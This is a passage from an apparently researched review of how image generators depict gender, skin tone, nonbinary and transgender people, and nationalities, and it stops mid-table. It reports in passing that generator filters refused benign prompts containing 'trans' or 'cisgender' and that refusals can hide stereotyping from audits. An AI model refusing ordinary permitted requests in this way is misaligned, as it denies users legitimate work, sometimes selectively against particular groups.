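Balestri tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available on 28 January 2026. He used four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt, 3,200 in all. The face-analysis program DeepFace then estimated each person's gender, race and age.

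DeepFace classified 93.7% of the people in Gemini's pictures as women and 70.6% of those in GPT Image's pictures as men. Both generators mostly drew young adults, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, had people, not software, classify the pictures. In March and April 2025 they generated 192 pictures from the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person", divided equally among DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They counted 141 women and 51 men, although they had predicted in a preregistered plan that men would outnumber women.

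The table combines the two sets of results. Each of the 2025 rows covers 64 pictures, and each of the 2026 rows covers 400.

| Generator | Date | Wording for the person | Classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | March–April 2025 | "a person" | 48.4% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | March–April 2025 | "a person" | 84.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | March–April 2025 | "a person" | 87.5% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | January 2026 | "a person" | 36.2% |
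| GPT Image 1.5 | January 2026 | "someone" | 72.5% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | January 2026 | "a human being" | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | January 2026 | "a person" | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | January 2026 | "a human being" | 86.5% |

A single prompt cannot establish a generator's default gender. GPT Image drew almost only men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone". When Weinmann and colleagues changed "person" to "competent person", the number of women fell from 141 to 45, and Stable Diffusion XL drew none in 64 pictures. Changing it to "warm person" made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that developers' attempts to correct earlier biases may explain the surplus of women, but add that the words "color portrait" could also have favoured women.

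These results mean that "the default person is a man" is no longer a safe generalisation about image generators. They do not refute the 2023 finding, which concerned an older model, a different prompt and a different measure. A near-even split like DALL-E 3's also shows nothing about how generators depict nonbinary people, because the researchers sorted every figure into one of two categories.

### The default is still light-skinned

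The finding about light skin has held up better. DeepFace classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures as white, and 96.9% in GPT Image's. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT Image's 1,600.

Balestri's measurements of skin colour complicate the result for Gemini. He corrected each picture for lighting, excluded the eyes, lips and eyebrows, and placed the remaining skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, dermatologists' six skin types from palest to darkest. For the prompt "a person", 94% of GPT Image's pictures fell into the two palest types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Just over half of Gemini's pictures were in the third type and about a sixth in the fourth.

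Many of the people in Gemini's pictures whom DeepFace classified as white therefore had medium skin tones. Balestri attributes some of this to the blush and warm make-up that the generators often gave women. DeepFace may also have labelled people white too readily, and the paper reports no comparison with human judgments of race. The 96% figure is thus more convincing for GPT Image than for Gemini. Still, the colour measurements, which don't depend on DeepFace's racial categories, show that both generators almost never drew people with the two darkest skin types.

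Weinmann and colleagues did not count race, but they noticed that people of colour were missing from almost all of their sets. A small test by the magazine *Gay Times* had a similar result (Ball, 2026, *AI is making the world straighter*). The magazine asked the latest version of ChatGPT ten times for a photorealistic picture of a happy couple on holiday, kissing while taking a selfie, and cleared the chatbot's memory of the first request before repeating it. All 20 people were white, thin and apparently in their late twenties or early thirties, and every couple appeared to be a man and a woman.

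Ten pictures are too few to show how rare same-sex couples are. If one couple in ten were visibly same-sex, a set of ten would contain none about 35% of the time. The pictures are better evidence that the generator repeats the same composition, since the man stood on the left and held the camera in all ten. If the generator chose his side at random, he would be on the left in all ten only about once in a thousand tries. However, the test was about the apparent sexuality of couples, not nonbinary people. As Ball acknowledges, the magazine could judge only appearances, and any of the 20 people could be nonbinary or bisexual.

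### Why 332 labels are not a count of nonbinary people

One study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), did give its software the option of labelling people nonbinary. It used five open models, two from the Flux family and three from the Stable Diffusion family, to generate more than 3.2 million pictures. Its 3,217 prompts described people in everyday activities, places and jobs, or with ordinary objects, without specifying gender. They used the terms "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". Overall, the models drew more men than women.

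To classify the pictures, the researchers first used a program to find each person and cut out that part of the image, so that the background would influence the result less. They then asked InternVL2-8B, a model that can answer questions about images, whether the person in each cut-out was female, male or unclear. In a separate run, they added "nonbinary" to the options, and the model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about one in 17,000.

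This number could be low because the generators rarely drew anyone who looked nonbinary to the model, or because the model rarely uses the label at all. The researchers' accuracy test doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. InternVL2-8B agreed with human labels for 228 of 229 photographs, but those labels recorded perceived gender, not how the people in the photographs described themselves. The test also used the original question, which had no nonbinary option.

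Suppose that the model had examined photographs of real people instead. Let *p* be the share of them who are nonbinary, *s* the share of nonbinary people whom the model labels nonbinary, and *f* the share of everyone else to whom it gives that label by mistake. The share of people who get the label is then:

labelled share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Two very different collections of photographs could produce the same 332 labels:

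- If 1% of the people were nonbinary, there would be about 56,757 of them. A model that recognised roughly six in every thousand, and never mislabelled anyone else, would give about 332 labels.
- If none of the people were nonbinary, a model that made one mistake in about 17,000 would also give 332 labels.

Nobody can calculate the number of nonbinary people from the labels without knowing *s* and *f*. For generated pictures, *p* also does not exist, because the figures have no gender of their own. The label shows only which figures matched what InternVL2-8B had learned to associate with the word "nonbinary".

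Girrbach and colleagues do not present the 332 labels as a measure of representation, because they say the number is too small for meaningful analysis and models like InternVL2-8B rarely use the label "nonbinary". They also checked a sample of the 302,829 pictures they had excluded because nobody in them had a clearly recognisable gender, in case some showed nonbinary-looking people. The sample contained people who were blurred, distant or partly covered, as well as infants, isolated body parts and nonhuman creatures. They report no evidence of nonbinary people in it, but that judgment also assumes that a viewer could recognise a nonbinary person from a picture.

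Another reason the researchers give for counting only men and women is that current generators do not produce features that clearly indicate a nonbinary gender. On the view that nonbinary people have no single look, this is not a defect, because no such features exist. A generator that added supposedly nonbinary features to its default pictures would raise the count of nonbinary people by repeating a stereotype.

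Human coders, like software, have to judge gender from appearance. Weinmann and colleagues classified each figure as a woman or a man, with no nonbinary category, because they thought identifying nonbinary people by sight would hardly be feasible. One researcher coded all the pictures and a second independently coded a fifth of them, with 100% agreement. This shows that they read the visible signs of gender in the same way. It may also mean that the generators drew very few people of ambiguous appearance, but the coders had no "unclear" option for recording them. Balestri likewise acknowledges that DeepFace's two gender categories exclude nonbinary people.

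### What would settle the question

No study can determine how many of the people in a set of default pictures are nonbinary, but researchers could test whether the pictures cover the range of ways nonbinary people look. They would need photographs of nonbinary people who had stated their gender and agreed to take part, along with similar photographs of men and women. Raters who did not know anyone's gender would score the real and generated people for masculine and feminine appearance on two separate scales, with a "can't tell" option. If the nonbinary people were spread across both scales while the generated people clustered at the conventionally masculine and feminine ends, the generator would be leaving out many of the ways nonbinary people look, as well as men and women who look like that.

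The test would need several prompts, because GPT Image treated "someone" and "a human being" so differently. It would also need people from more than one country, since a haircut or garment that seems masculine in one place may not in another.

A second test would be to show the same fifty pictures of "a person" to nonbinary people, men and women from the same places, and ask whether any of the pictures could be of them. If nonbinary participants said no much more often than the others, that would be good evidence that the default excludes them. Under the community view, this is the evidence needed, and collecting it doesn't require anyone to guess a stranger's gender. The test would need far more nonbinary participants than the three whom Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed.

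Researchers could also ask for pictures that include written clues to the person's gender. For example, they could request "a person wearing a conference badge that shows their name and pronouns" several hundred times and count the badges with "they/them" on them. The count would be imperfect, because some nonbinary people use "he" or "she" and some people who use "they" are not nonbinary. Mentioning pronouns in the prompt would also probably make "they/them" badges more common than if the generator added badges unprompted. If almost none appeared even then, that would be strong evidence that the generator leaves nonbinary people out by default.

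## What generators draw when the prompt names a nonbinary or transgender person

In the earliest detailed study, putting "nonbinary" or "transgender" in a prompt added flags, lettering and nudity to the pictures. Later reports describe pink and purple hair, though in one test "non-binary" had little effect on a generator's pictures. No published study appears to have tested OpenAI's GPT Image models or Google's Gemini image models with nonbinary prompts, so this evidence comes from other or older systems.

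### Flags, lettering and nudity in early generators

Ungless and colleagues examined images from DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E mini, a free model that went viral in the summer of 2022, before they surveyed non-cisgender people about possible policies. They wrote ten prompt templates. Five were bare phrases such as "A transgender person", and five adapted web captions to resemble commercial requests, such as one for a picture of a person at a corporate event.

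The researchers filled the templates with ten identity words: cisgender, transgender, trans, nonbinary, enby (short for nonbinary), genderqueer, gender non-conforming, queer, latinx and Two-Spirit. Latinx is a gender-neutral word for people of Latin American descent. Some Indigenous people in North America use Two-Spirit for genders outside the Western categories of man and woman. For comparison, some prompts had no identity word, such as "a woman". They call these prompts implicitly cisgender, because captions that don't mention trans status almost always describe cisgender people. Varying the nouns and pronouns brought the total to 231 prompts, and each generator made four pictures per prompt.

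Six annotators based in Europe labelled 984 of the pictures. They rated photorealism on a four-point scale and recorded features such as flags, text or symbols, visible faces, and implied nudity of the torso or crotch. Two annotators labelled an extra 100 pictures to test their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.8. It was 1.00 for whether a person was present but only 0.56 for flags.

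| Feature | Result by type of identity word | Compared with implicitly cisgender prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text or symbols | Nonbinary 28% | Significantly more (p = 0.038) |
| Flags | Queer 18%, latinx 15%, trans 12% | Significantly more for queer (p < 0.001) |
| Nudity | Two-Spirit 14%, trans 12%, cisgender 8% | Significantly more for Two-Spirit (p = 0.009) and trans (p = 0.016) |
| Photorealism | Latinx 2.8, Two-Spirit 2.2 | Implicitly cisgender prompts averaged 2.7 |

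The result for text and symbols is the weakest of these. The study compared several groups on several features, and about one comparison in twenty would reach p = 0.05 by chance. The difference in flags for queer terms is too large to be due to chance, but the annotators disagreed, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The percentages combine all three generators, so they don't show which one was responsible.

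The researchers' examples suggest that much of the nudity came from Stable Diffusion. They gave it two prompts about men touring a public park in summer, identical except for the word "transgender", and the one that included it produced far more nudity. The 8% for prompts that said "cisgender" is odd, since the word describes most people. The researchers suggest that the letters "gender" in the word may have been enough to cause the effect.

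Pictures of transgender women often had features that viewers usually read as masculine. When the researchers asked DALL-E 2 for a transgender woman at a corporate event, every woman in their example had a feature such as a muscular frame or facial hair, and all were white. Some transgender women do look like this, as the researchers point out, so the problem is that the generator showed no others. The researchers did not count how often these features appeared. *AI Image Generators Grapple with Transness*, an essay from Ashoka University, describes similar pictures from DALL-E 2, but it too relies on a few examples.

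Stable Diffusion's filter replaced some pictures with black squares, most often when the prompt said "transgender". One prompt could produce three pictures and one black square, so the filter was reacting to the pictures, not the wording. The filter also let through some graphic images of genitalia.

DALL-E 2 refused some requests for a portrait of a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch when the prompt included "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but accepted versions that said only "man", "woman" or "person". Ungless and colleagues suspect that combining "stroking" with a word for trans status triggered the refusals. Since "cisgender" also led to refusals, the filter may have associated any such word with sexual content.

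### Two-Spirit people drawn as pairs

All three generators often drew two people when asked for a "Two-Spirit" person. Asked for a Two-Spirit man at a corporate event, DALL-E mini drew pairs of figures that the researchers describe as seeming subhuman. The figures from all three generators typically wore an approximation of "traditional" Indigenous American clothing, and many pictures were cartoonish or abstract.

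The researchers conclude that DALL-E mini treated "Two-Spirit" as a term for two people. This is plausible, because the term is probably rare in web captions, while "two" is common and usually means the picture shows two of something. But in the researchers' early trials, prompts naming some other queer identities had also produced pairs, which suggests that photographs of couples may be part of the cause. Testing made-up terms such as "two-river man" would help separate the explanations. If they also produced pairs, the word "two" was probably responsible.

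The doubling and the clothing are different kinds of harm. The doubling doesn't reflect any stereotype about Two-Spirit people, so it is a case of the system working worse for one group. The clothing is a stereotype, because it presents living people as part of a ceremonial past even when the prompt asks for an office party. One of the people Ungless and colleagues interviewed had feared that generators would show Indigenous non-cisgender people in religious dress and not as "normal".

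### Pink and purple hair

Hair colour, the best-known marker, was not on the annotators' list, so their study can't show how often it appeared in 2022. The evidence for it comes mainly from examples. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) included a few DALL-E pictures of "a non-binary person" in an appendix and remarked on how alike they were, but did not measure the similarity.

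In April 2024, Reece Rogers published "Here's How Generative AI Depicts Queer People" in the technology magazine *WIRED*. Taylor and colleagues cite the article as showing that DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, produced highly stereotyped queer people, such as people with purple hair. Xtra Magazine, a Canadian LGBTQ publication, quotes Rogers as describing the generated lesbians as having nose rings and stern expressions, and the gay men as fashionable and muscular. Rogers called the result "a simplistic, whitewashed version of queer life". These observations show that purple hair appeared in the output of products from at least two companies, but not how often.

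The same month, the Cass Review, a British government-funded report for NHS England on gender care for children and teenagers, included a picture of a child with short pink and blonde hair (p. 233). PinkNews' *Cass report used AI-generated image of gender non-conforming child* (2024) traced the picture to Adobe Stock, a library of pictures for sale, where it was titled "Non-binary teen in school hallways with kids in background. Generative AI." A search of the library for "non-binary teenager" brought up many more AI-generated teenagers with short pink hair and piercings.

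404 Media's *Review Used By UK to Limit Gender Affirming Care* found that the picture belonged to a series of 35, in which everyone with pink or purple hair was labeled nonbinary. The teenagers labeled nonbinary had nearly the same haircut and posed only with each other, while other group pictures were labeled "happy teenage students". Cass's team told 404 Media that its stock pictures were "some real and some AI" and that it had tried to avoid pictures that could identify anyone.

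The Cass picture is weak evidence of what a generator draws when the only description in the prompt is "nonbinary". The seller may have asked for pink hair or kept only the pictures that had it, and neither article identifies the generator. The picture is better evidence of how pink hair spreads as a marker of being nonbinary, since someone made it, captioned it with that link, and put it in a library where the report's team found it. The team's reason for using artificial children was understandable, because a photograph of a real child could have exposed that child to abuse.

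### A generator that mostly ignored "non-binary"

Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, in *Exclusive Flux* (2025), found almost the opposite problem. They tested Fluxmania V, a version of the Flux image model, with 30 prompts for photographs of a romantic couple, changing one detail at a time, such as place, nationality, age or a word for the couple's identity. They made 160 pictures per prompt and sorted the couples by how the people looked.

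| Words in the prompt | Man and woman | Two women | Two men | At least one person who looked nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "romantic couple" | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| "romantic couple at a Pride Parade" | 75.0% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| "romantic non-binary couple" | 85.6% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| "romantic queer couple" | 57.5% | 0.6% | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| "romantic lesbian couple" | 24.4% | 74.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
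| "romantic gay couple" | 17.5% | 0% | 79.4% | 3.1% |

When Vonderhaar and colleagues asked Flux for a non-binary couple, only six of 160 pictures included someone who looked nonbinary to the researchers. Setting the scene at a Pride parade produced twelve, but the difference could easily be chance. The words "gay" and "lesbian" had a much clearer effect, changing most of the pictures. The researchers conclude that Flux is unfamiliar with the term "non-binary".

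When the researchers did classify someone as nonbinary, that person was a masculine-looking figure in feminine clothing 97.7% of the time. This may partly result from how they sorted the pictures. They relied on conventional signs of gender, which they acknowledge are limiting. A man's build in a dress is easy to recognise as unconventional, but a short-haired woman in a suit might have been counted as half of a lesbian or heterosexual couple. The study therefore can't show how many of the couples could be nonbinary, but it does show that the word "nonbinary" changed the pictures much less than "gay" or "lesbian" did.

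The generator's strong default may be another reason for this. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators follow requests that contradict a stereotype, using scenes in which a neutral prompt tended to produce the stereotype. In scenes where Qwen-Image drew the stereotype every time from a neutral prompt, it followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for a woman mover, it drew a man in every sampled picture. If a generator can override a word as common as "woman", it could also override "non-binary" when nearly all the couples it draws are a man and a woman.

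When a prompt names an identity, a generator can therefore fail by adding a standard set of markers, such as pink hair or flags, or by drawing nearly the same picture it would have drawn without the word. A study that counts only stereotypes would miss the second failure, because those pictures contain none of the markers.

### How viewers read gender in the pictures

Collyer-Hoar, Rubegni and colleagues (2025), in *Suits as Masculine and Flowers as Feminine*, had 111 participants rate the gender expression in 216 AI-generated pictures for masculinity, femininity and neutrality. The ratings leaned masculine, most strongly for pictures labelled "androgyne", a word for someone whose gender combines or falls between masculine and feminine.

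The masculine ratings have at least two possible explanations. The generator may draw androgynous people with more masculine features, as Flux did with the few people who looked nonbinary to Vonderhaar and colleagues. Or viewers may treat masculine looks as neutral and see a person as masculine unless something looks feminine. Showing the same participants photographs of real androgynous people would help distinguish these explanations. If they also rated the photographs as masculine, the viewers' perception would be at least partly responsible.

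Rating masculinity and femininity separately can distinguish pictures that would score alike on a single scale from "masculine" to "feminine". A person with a full beard and a floral dress would land near the middle of the single scale, and so would a person with cropped hair, no make-up and a plain grey jumper. With separate ratings, the first would score high on both and the second low on both. If a generator drew only bearded people in dresses for "nonbinary", its pictures would look balanced on the single scale, but separate ratings would show that they were all high in both masculinity and femininity.

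*NonbAInary* (2026), an interactive installation presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, uses two such scales to form what its creators call the Gender Diamond. Visitors judge AI-generated portraits on accuracy, meaning how closely each portrait matches their own gender stereotypes, and on discrimination, meaning whether they see it as ethically harmful. This definition of accuracy is unusual but helpful, since matching a stereotype, such as purple hair, can make a portrait both accurate and harmful. The installation is a way to get people thinking about bias and does not measure how often a generator produces it.

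### Nonbinary people from 27 countries

Ghosh and Caliskan included prompts for "a person of nonbinary gender" from each of the 27 countries they studied. The table shows some of their similarity scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1. A higher score means two sets of pictures were more alike.

| Country | "Nonbinary" compared with "nonbinary from" the country | "Person" compared with "person from" the country | "Person from" compared with "nonbinary from" the country |
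|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| USA | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Australia | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Mexico | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Pakistan | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Ethiopia | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Egypt | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In the first column of scores, pictures of a nonbinary person with no stated country looked most like those of a nonbinary person from the USA, the UK or Australia. The second column has nearly the same pattern, so the Western default was not specific to nonbinary people. The country made little difference to the picture of a British person but a large difference to that of an Ethiopian, while the gender phrase made a large difference to both.

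When Bianchi and colleagues changed a DALL-E prompt from "a person in Ethiopia" to "a non-binary person in Ethiopia", the pictures gained Western clothes and hairstyles and rainbows, and the people looked younger. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not seem to do this strongly. If it had, its nonbinary Ethiopians should have resembled its nonbinary people from prompts naming no country more than its Ethiopians in general resembled its people from prompts naming no country. Both similarity scores were 0.34, and the nonbinary score was not higher for any of the 27 countries.

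This is only a rough check, because pictures of nonbinary people may have varied more in style, which would lower all their scores. Still, it gives no sign that the pattern in DALL-E extended to Stable Diffusion. Bianchi and colleagues' example shows that the problem can occur, but finding out how often would require counting Western clothes and rainbows across many pictures.

Pictures of a nonbinary person from Asia had a similarity score of 0.70 with pictures of nonbinary people from both China and Japan, but only 0.31 with those from India. When the prompts said just "person", the score for India was 0.49. By this measure, the generator's nonbinary Asians looked East Asian, and they resembled Indians even less than the Asians it drew for "person" did.

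Ghosh and Caliskan also scored the pictures with a program that detects sexual content. The average "sexy" score was 0.10 for nonbinary people, 0.04 for men and 0.26 for women. Stable Diffusion's own filter blacked out some pictures of nonbinary people from Brazil, Argentina, Venezuela and Russia. Ungless and colleagues measured the strongest sexualisation for trans and Two-Spirit terms, so their finding may not apply equally to the word "nonbinary".

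### Hijra people and other genders outside the West

Many societies have their own names for people who are neither men nor women. Apart from the work on Two-Spirit people, there is very little research on how generators depict such groups. No study appears to have analyzed generated pictures of hijra people, although the hijra are among the largest and best-known of these communities in the world.

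*The gendered dress of DALL-E 2*, the closest Indian study, used prompts that did not name a gender identity, such as one for a farmer growing crops in rural Punjab. Mubashir sorted the figures by their clothing into Indian men, Indian women and "ambiguous" Indians, and concluded that DALL-E 2 excluded the ambiguous group. The study shows that the pictures followed conventional gendered dress by default, but not what DALL-E 2 would have drawn if asked for a hijra farmer.

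Such a prompt could fail in the same way as "Two-Spirit", with the generator putting the farmer in ceremonial dress in a field. Translating the identity term could also cause errors. Given "a nonbinary person from India", the generator might add rainbow pins from American photographs, while "a hijra person" might lead it to draw on pictures that journalists and tourists took of hijra people at weddings and festivals. Ungless and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. A good test would use both terms, in Hindi and other Indian languages as well as English, and have hijra people judge the results.

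### When a marker stereotypes and its absence hides

A user who asks for a nonbinary person may want viewers to recognise the person as nonbinary. The generator can add a marker, such as coloured hair or a flag, but this repeats a stereotype. Without a marker, many viewers will see a man or a woman. Eddie Ungless described the underlying problem in an article carried by the AI Incident Database: "The norm is seen as neutral and is almost invisible." Viewers assume that a person in a picture is cisgender unless something indicates otherwise.

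Some nonbinary people do have pink hair, and it may even be more common among them than among other people. The numbers below are invented to show why that doesn't make it a good marker. Suppose that a town has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are nonbinary, and that brightly coloured hair is three times as common among nonbinary people:

- 15% of the 100 nonbinary people have it, which makes 15 people.
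- 5% of the other 9,900 have it, which makes 495 people.

Only 15 of the 510 people with bright hair, or about 3%, are nonbinary, and 85 of the 100 nonbinary people don't have bright hair. A generator that gave bright hair to nine in ten nonbinary people would exaggerate a real difference, showing bright hair among them at six times the actual rate. Viewers would also learn to take bright hair as a sign that someone is nonbinary, which would be wrong about 97% of the time.

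Automatic tests can make this worse. Dai and colleagues checked which traits a generator could draw and a model could then recognise in the picture. Sexual orientation mostly failed this check. In at least 91% of the neutral pictures in that category, the two judging models detected neither of the orientations being compared. The researchers therefore kept these prompts separate and warned that a low rate of stereotypes on them doesn't mean that the generator avoids stereotyping. Gender identity raises the same difficulty. If a developer trained a generator to pass a test of whether its pictures show a nonbinary person, the easiest way to pass would be to draw purple hair more often.

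There is some evidence that reducing stereotypes can make a person's gender harder to recognize, though it concerns men and women. *Strike a POSE* (2026) tested a way to reduce differences in how generators depict men and women in the same job. The method kept the requested gender but softened the signs of it, and the share of women whose gender was classed as ambiguous by an image-describing model rose from 13% to 21%. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the picture, since a less stereotyped picture of a woman at work may be an improvement even if software can't identify her gender as easily.

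Nonbinary people are hardest to depict when a single picture has to identify them by appearance alone. A caption, a speech bubble or a name badge with pronouns can identify someone as nonbinary without changing the person's face or hair. A set of pictures can also show more variety than one picture can. Ten portraits for an article about nonbinary people could include one with pink hair, one with a grey beard and one in a headscarf, and the headline would tell readers that they are nonbinary. A user who needs one picture without words may still have to choose between a stereotype and a person whom viewers will misread.

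### What would show whether newer models do better

Several large audits of recent systems left out nonbinary people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) collected 51,300 pictures from 27 systems, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. It used 14 terms for ethnicity or nationality, but its only words for sex were "female" and "male". Balestri tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 with neutral prompts only. *Strike a POSE* covered four open generators and two genders. Dai and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but only with prompts that did not state the relevant trait.

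The most direct test would repeat the prompts that Ungless and colleagues used. DALL-E 2 is no longer available, but the researchers kept its pictures and share them on request. Annotators could label these pictures alongside new ones from current models, without knowing which model made each one. They would use the original list of features, plus hair colour and piercings, which the study did not count.

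*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) makes a similar comparison of model generations for men and women in various occupations. Its preliminary test of GPT Image 1 had only 20 pictures per occupation, so its margins of error were about 20 percentage points. A study would need about 130 pictures of nonbinary people from each model to detect a fall in text and symbols from 28% of pictures to 14%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference.

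To test whether a model has stopped stereotyping nonbinary people, researchers would need to compare its pictures of "a nonbinary person" with its pictures of "a person" and rate both sets on separate scales for masculinity and femininity. Counting stereotyped markers would not be enough, because a model that ignored the word "nonbinary" would also produce fewer of them. If the markers became rare and the nonbinary pictures varied widely on both scales, the model would have neither stereotyped nonbinary people nor ignored the word. If the two sets were the same and both were narrow, the model would only have replaced the stereotype with its default picture of a person.

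The researchers should also count every refusal as a result. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of Dai and colleagues' neutral prompts. A model that refused most requests for pictures of transgender people could look free of stereotypes if researchers judged only the pictures it produced.

Finally, nonbinary and transgender people would need to judge the pictures, with separate panels in several countries. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* reports that, in work with disability organisations, community leads found it hard to compare two pictures that were wrong in different ways and could not consistently separate poor representation from poor image quality. They therefore gave each picture one overall score. Panels should also score whole sets of pictures of nonbinary people, because pink hair may be fine in one portrait but a stereotype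 if it appears in fifty.

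## What generators draw when the prompt names a nationality

Naming a country in a prompt often changes people's clothes, surroundings and apparent wealth, even when the rest of the prompt gives no reason for it. Researchers have tested this much more widely than prompts about nonbinary people, covering up to 206 nationalities. The effect tends to be strongest for countries in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Determining how much of it is wrong is harder. A pharaoh's headcloth on a passenger flying to Cairo is clearly a mistake, but many Sudanese men do wear white robes, so a robe is a mistake only in some settings, or when almost every picture has one.

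### Early findings: cars, hats and flags

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* describes what Stable Diffusion produced when asked for photos of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. Pictures of men with their houses differed in a similar way. The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce images of war.

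More explicit prompts did not fix this. "An African man and his mansion" still produced a simple or broken building. When the researchers asked for a wealthy African man and his house, the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same. Google's image search did find an African man in front of an ornate house, so such photographs existed on the web. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a policy brief about this work by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), describes their attempts to steer the model away from stereotypes as largely unsuccessful.

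The researchers displayed two random pictures for each nationality prompt and gave no counts, so the pictures show what Stable Diffusion could produce but not how often it did so. They deliberately chose striking cases, arguing that vivid examples often move people to act more than statistics do.

They did count pictures of household objects, generating 100 from each prompt that named no place. CLIP classified all of the backyards, 99% of the front doors and armchairs, and 96% of the kitchens as more North American than Asian or African. Europe was not one of the options, so a typical Danish kitchen would probably have counted as North American.

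Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, counted pictures of people in October 2023. According to Online Journalism Awards' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, the journalists gave the generator Midjourney five prompts, for a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food. They adapted each prompt for China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States and made 100 pictures of each combination, 3,000 in all.

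Of Midjourney's 100 pictures of "a Mexican person", 99 had a sombrero or a similar hat. If it drew each picture independently, the true rate of such hats was very probably above 94%. Of the pictures of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show men, whereas 94 of the pictures of "an American person" showed women. According to Longreads' *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023), most of the Americans were light-skinned and posed in front of the American flag, so Midjourney used a national symbol for the United States too.

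Some of the Indians wore headdresses in a Native American style, probably because "Indian" has two meanings in English and Midjourney mixed them. "A person from India" would have been a safer prompt. The Mexicans' hats are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because "Mexican" is not ambiguous in this way.

### Known stereotypes in 135 nationalities

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) extended the counting to 135 nationalities in *ViSAGe*. They started from SeeGULL, a list that pairs nationalities with stereotypes, such as Mexicans with sombreros and Germans with being practical. A picture can't show some of these attributes, such as being practical, so three annotators judged which of the list's 1,994 attributes it could show. The researchers kept the 385 that all three said it could.

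Stable Diffusion 1.4 then made 15 pictures for each nationality, 2,025 in all. Annotators living in the United States, who were not told the nationality, chose the attributes they could see in each picture. Their options were the visual stereotypes of that nationality and an equal number of visual attributes picked at random from the rest of the list. They judged 40,057 picture-attribute pairs.

The main score for each nationality is a ratio:

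stereotypical tendency = average rate at which annotators saw the stereotypes / average rate at which they saw the random attributes

Jha and colleagues found that, on average, annotators saw the stereotypes three times as often as the random attributes. For Nigerians, the ratio was 27. For some nationalities, including Togolese and Swedes, annotators saw none of the random attributes, so the ratio had no finite value. About half of the pictures of Bangladeshis looked "poor" to the annotators.

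Real photographs could also score well above 1, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that the pictures were wrong. SeeGULL's entries include "dark" for Sudanese people and "brown" for Indians, which would fit many real photographs. Random attributes can be as specific as "blonde haired" or "champagne", and few photographs of Sudanese people would match either. The study had no set of photographs for comparison. The amount of evidence also varied between countries, as the list had 63 visual stereotypes for Australians but only one for each of about 30 other nationalities.

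The researchers' other test compared pictures within each nationality. They made one set from a plain prompt, such as "a Bangladeshi person", one with a stereotype added, such as "poor", and one with an attribute that was not a stereotype of that nationality, such as "rich". They compared the sets' CLIP embeddings and found that for 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain pictures were more similar to the stereotyped set than to the third set. This comparison is fairer in one way, because skin colour and other common features of a country's people should affect all three sets.

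This comparison has a different weakness, which is that an attribute that is not a stereotype may simply be unusual in that country. A German in a sombrero should look different from an ordinary German, even if the generator is accurate. The example of wealth is more convincing, since it is not strange for a person to be rich. Pictures of rich Bangladeshis, poor Bangladeshis and Bangladeshis in general all looked much alike, whereas pictures of rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different. Adding an attribute generally changed the pictures less for countries in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania).

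### Traditional dress in everyday activities

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) tested whether image generators show people in traditional dress when the prompt describes an ordinary activity. Each prompt named a country and one of five activities. DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also known as Nano Banana Pro) each made one picture per prompt, for a total of 2,060 pictures across 206 nationalities. OpenAI's system blocked prompts naming South Sudan, Sudan or Myanmar, so the study left out all three.

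A picture counted as traditional if anyone in it wore clothing that looked traditional for the country or its region. For the two sports, Alsudais also recorded whether any participant wore something impractical, such as a robe or a business suit. Each activity in the table covers 412 pictures. The last row combines all five activities (2,060 pictures) for traditional dress and the two sports (824 pictures) for impractical dress.

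| Activity | Traditional dress | Impractical dress |
|---|---|---|
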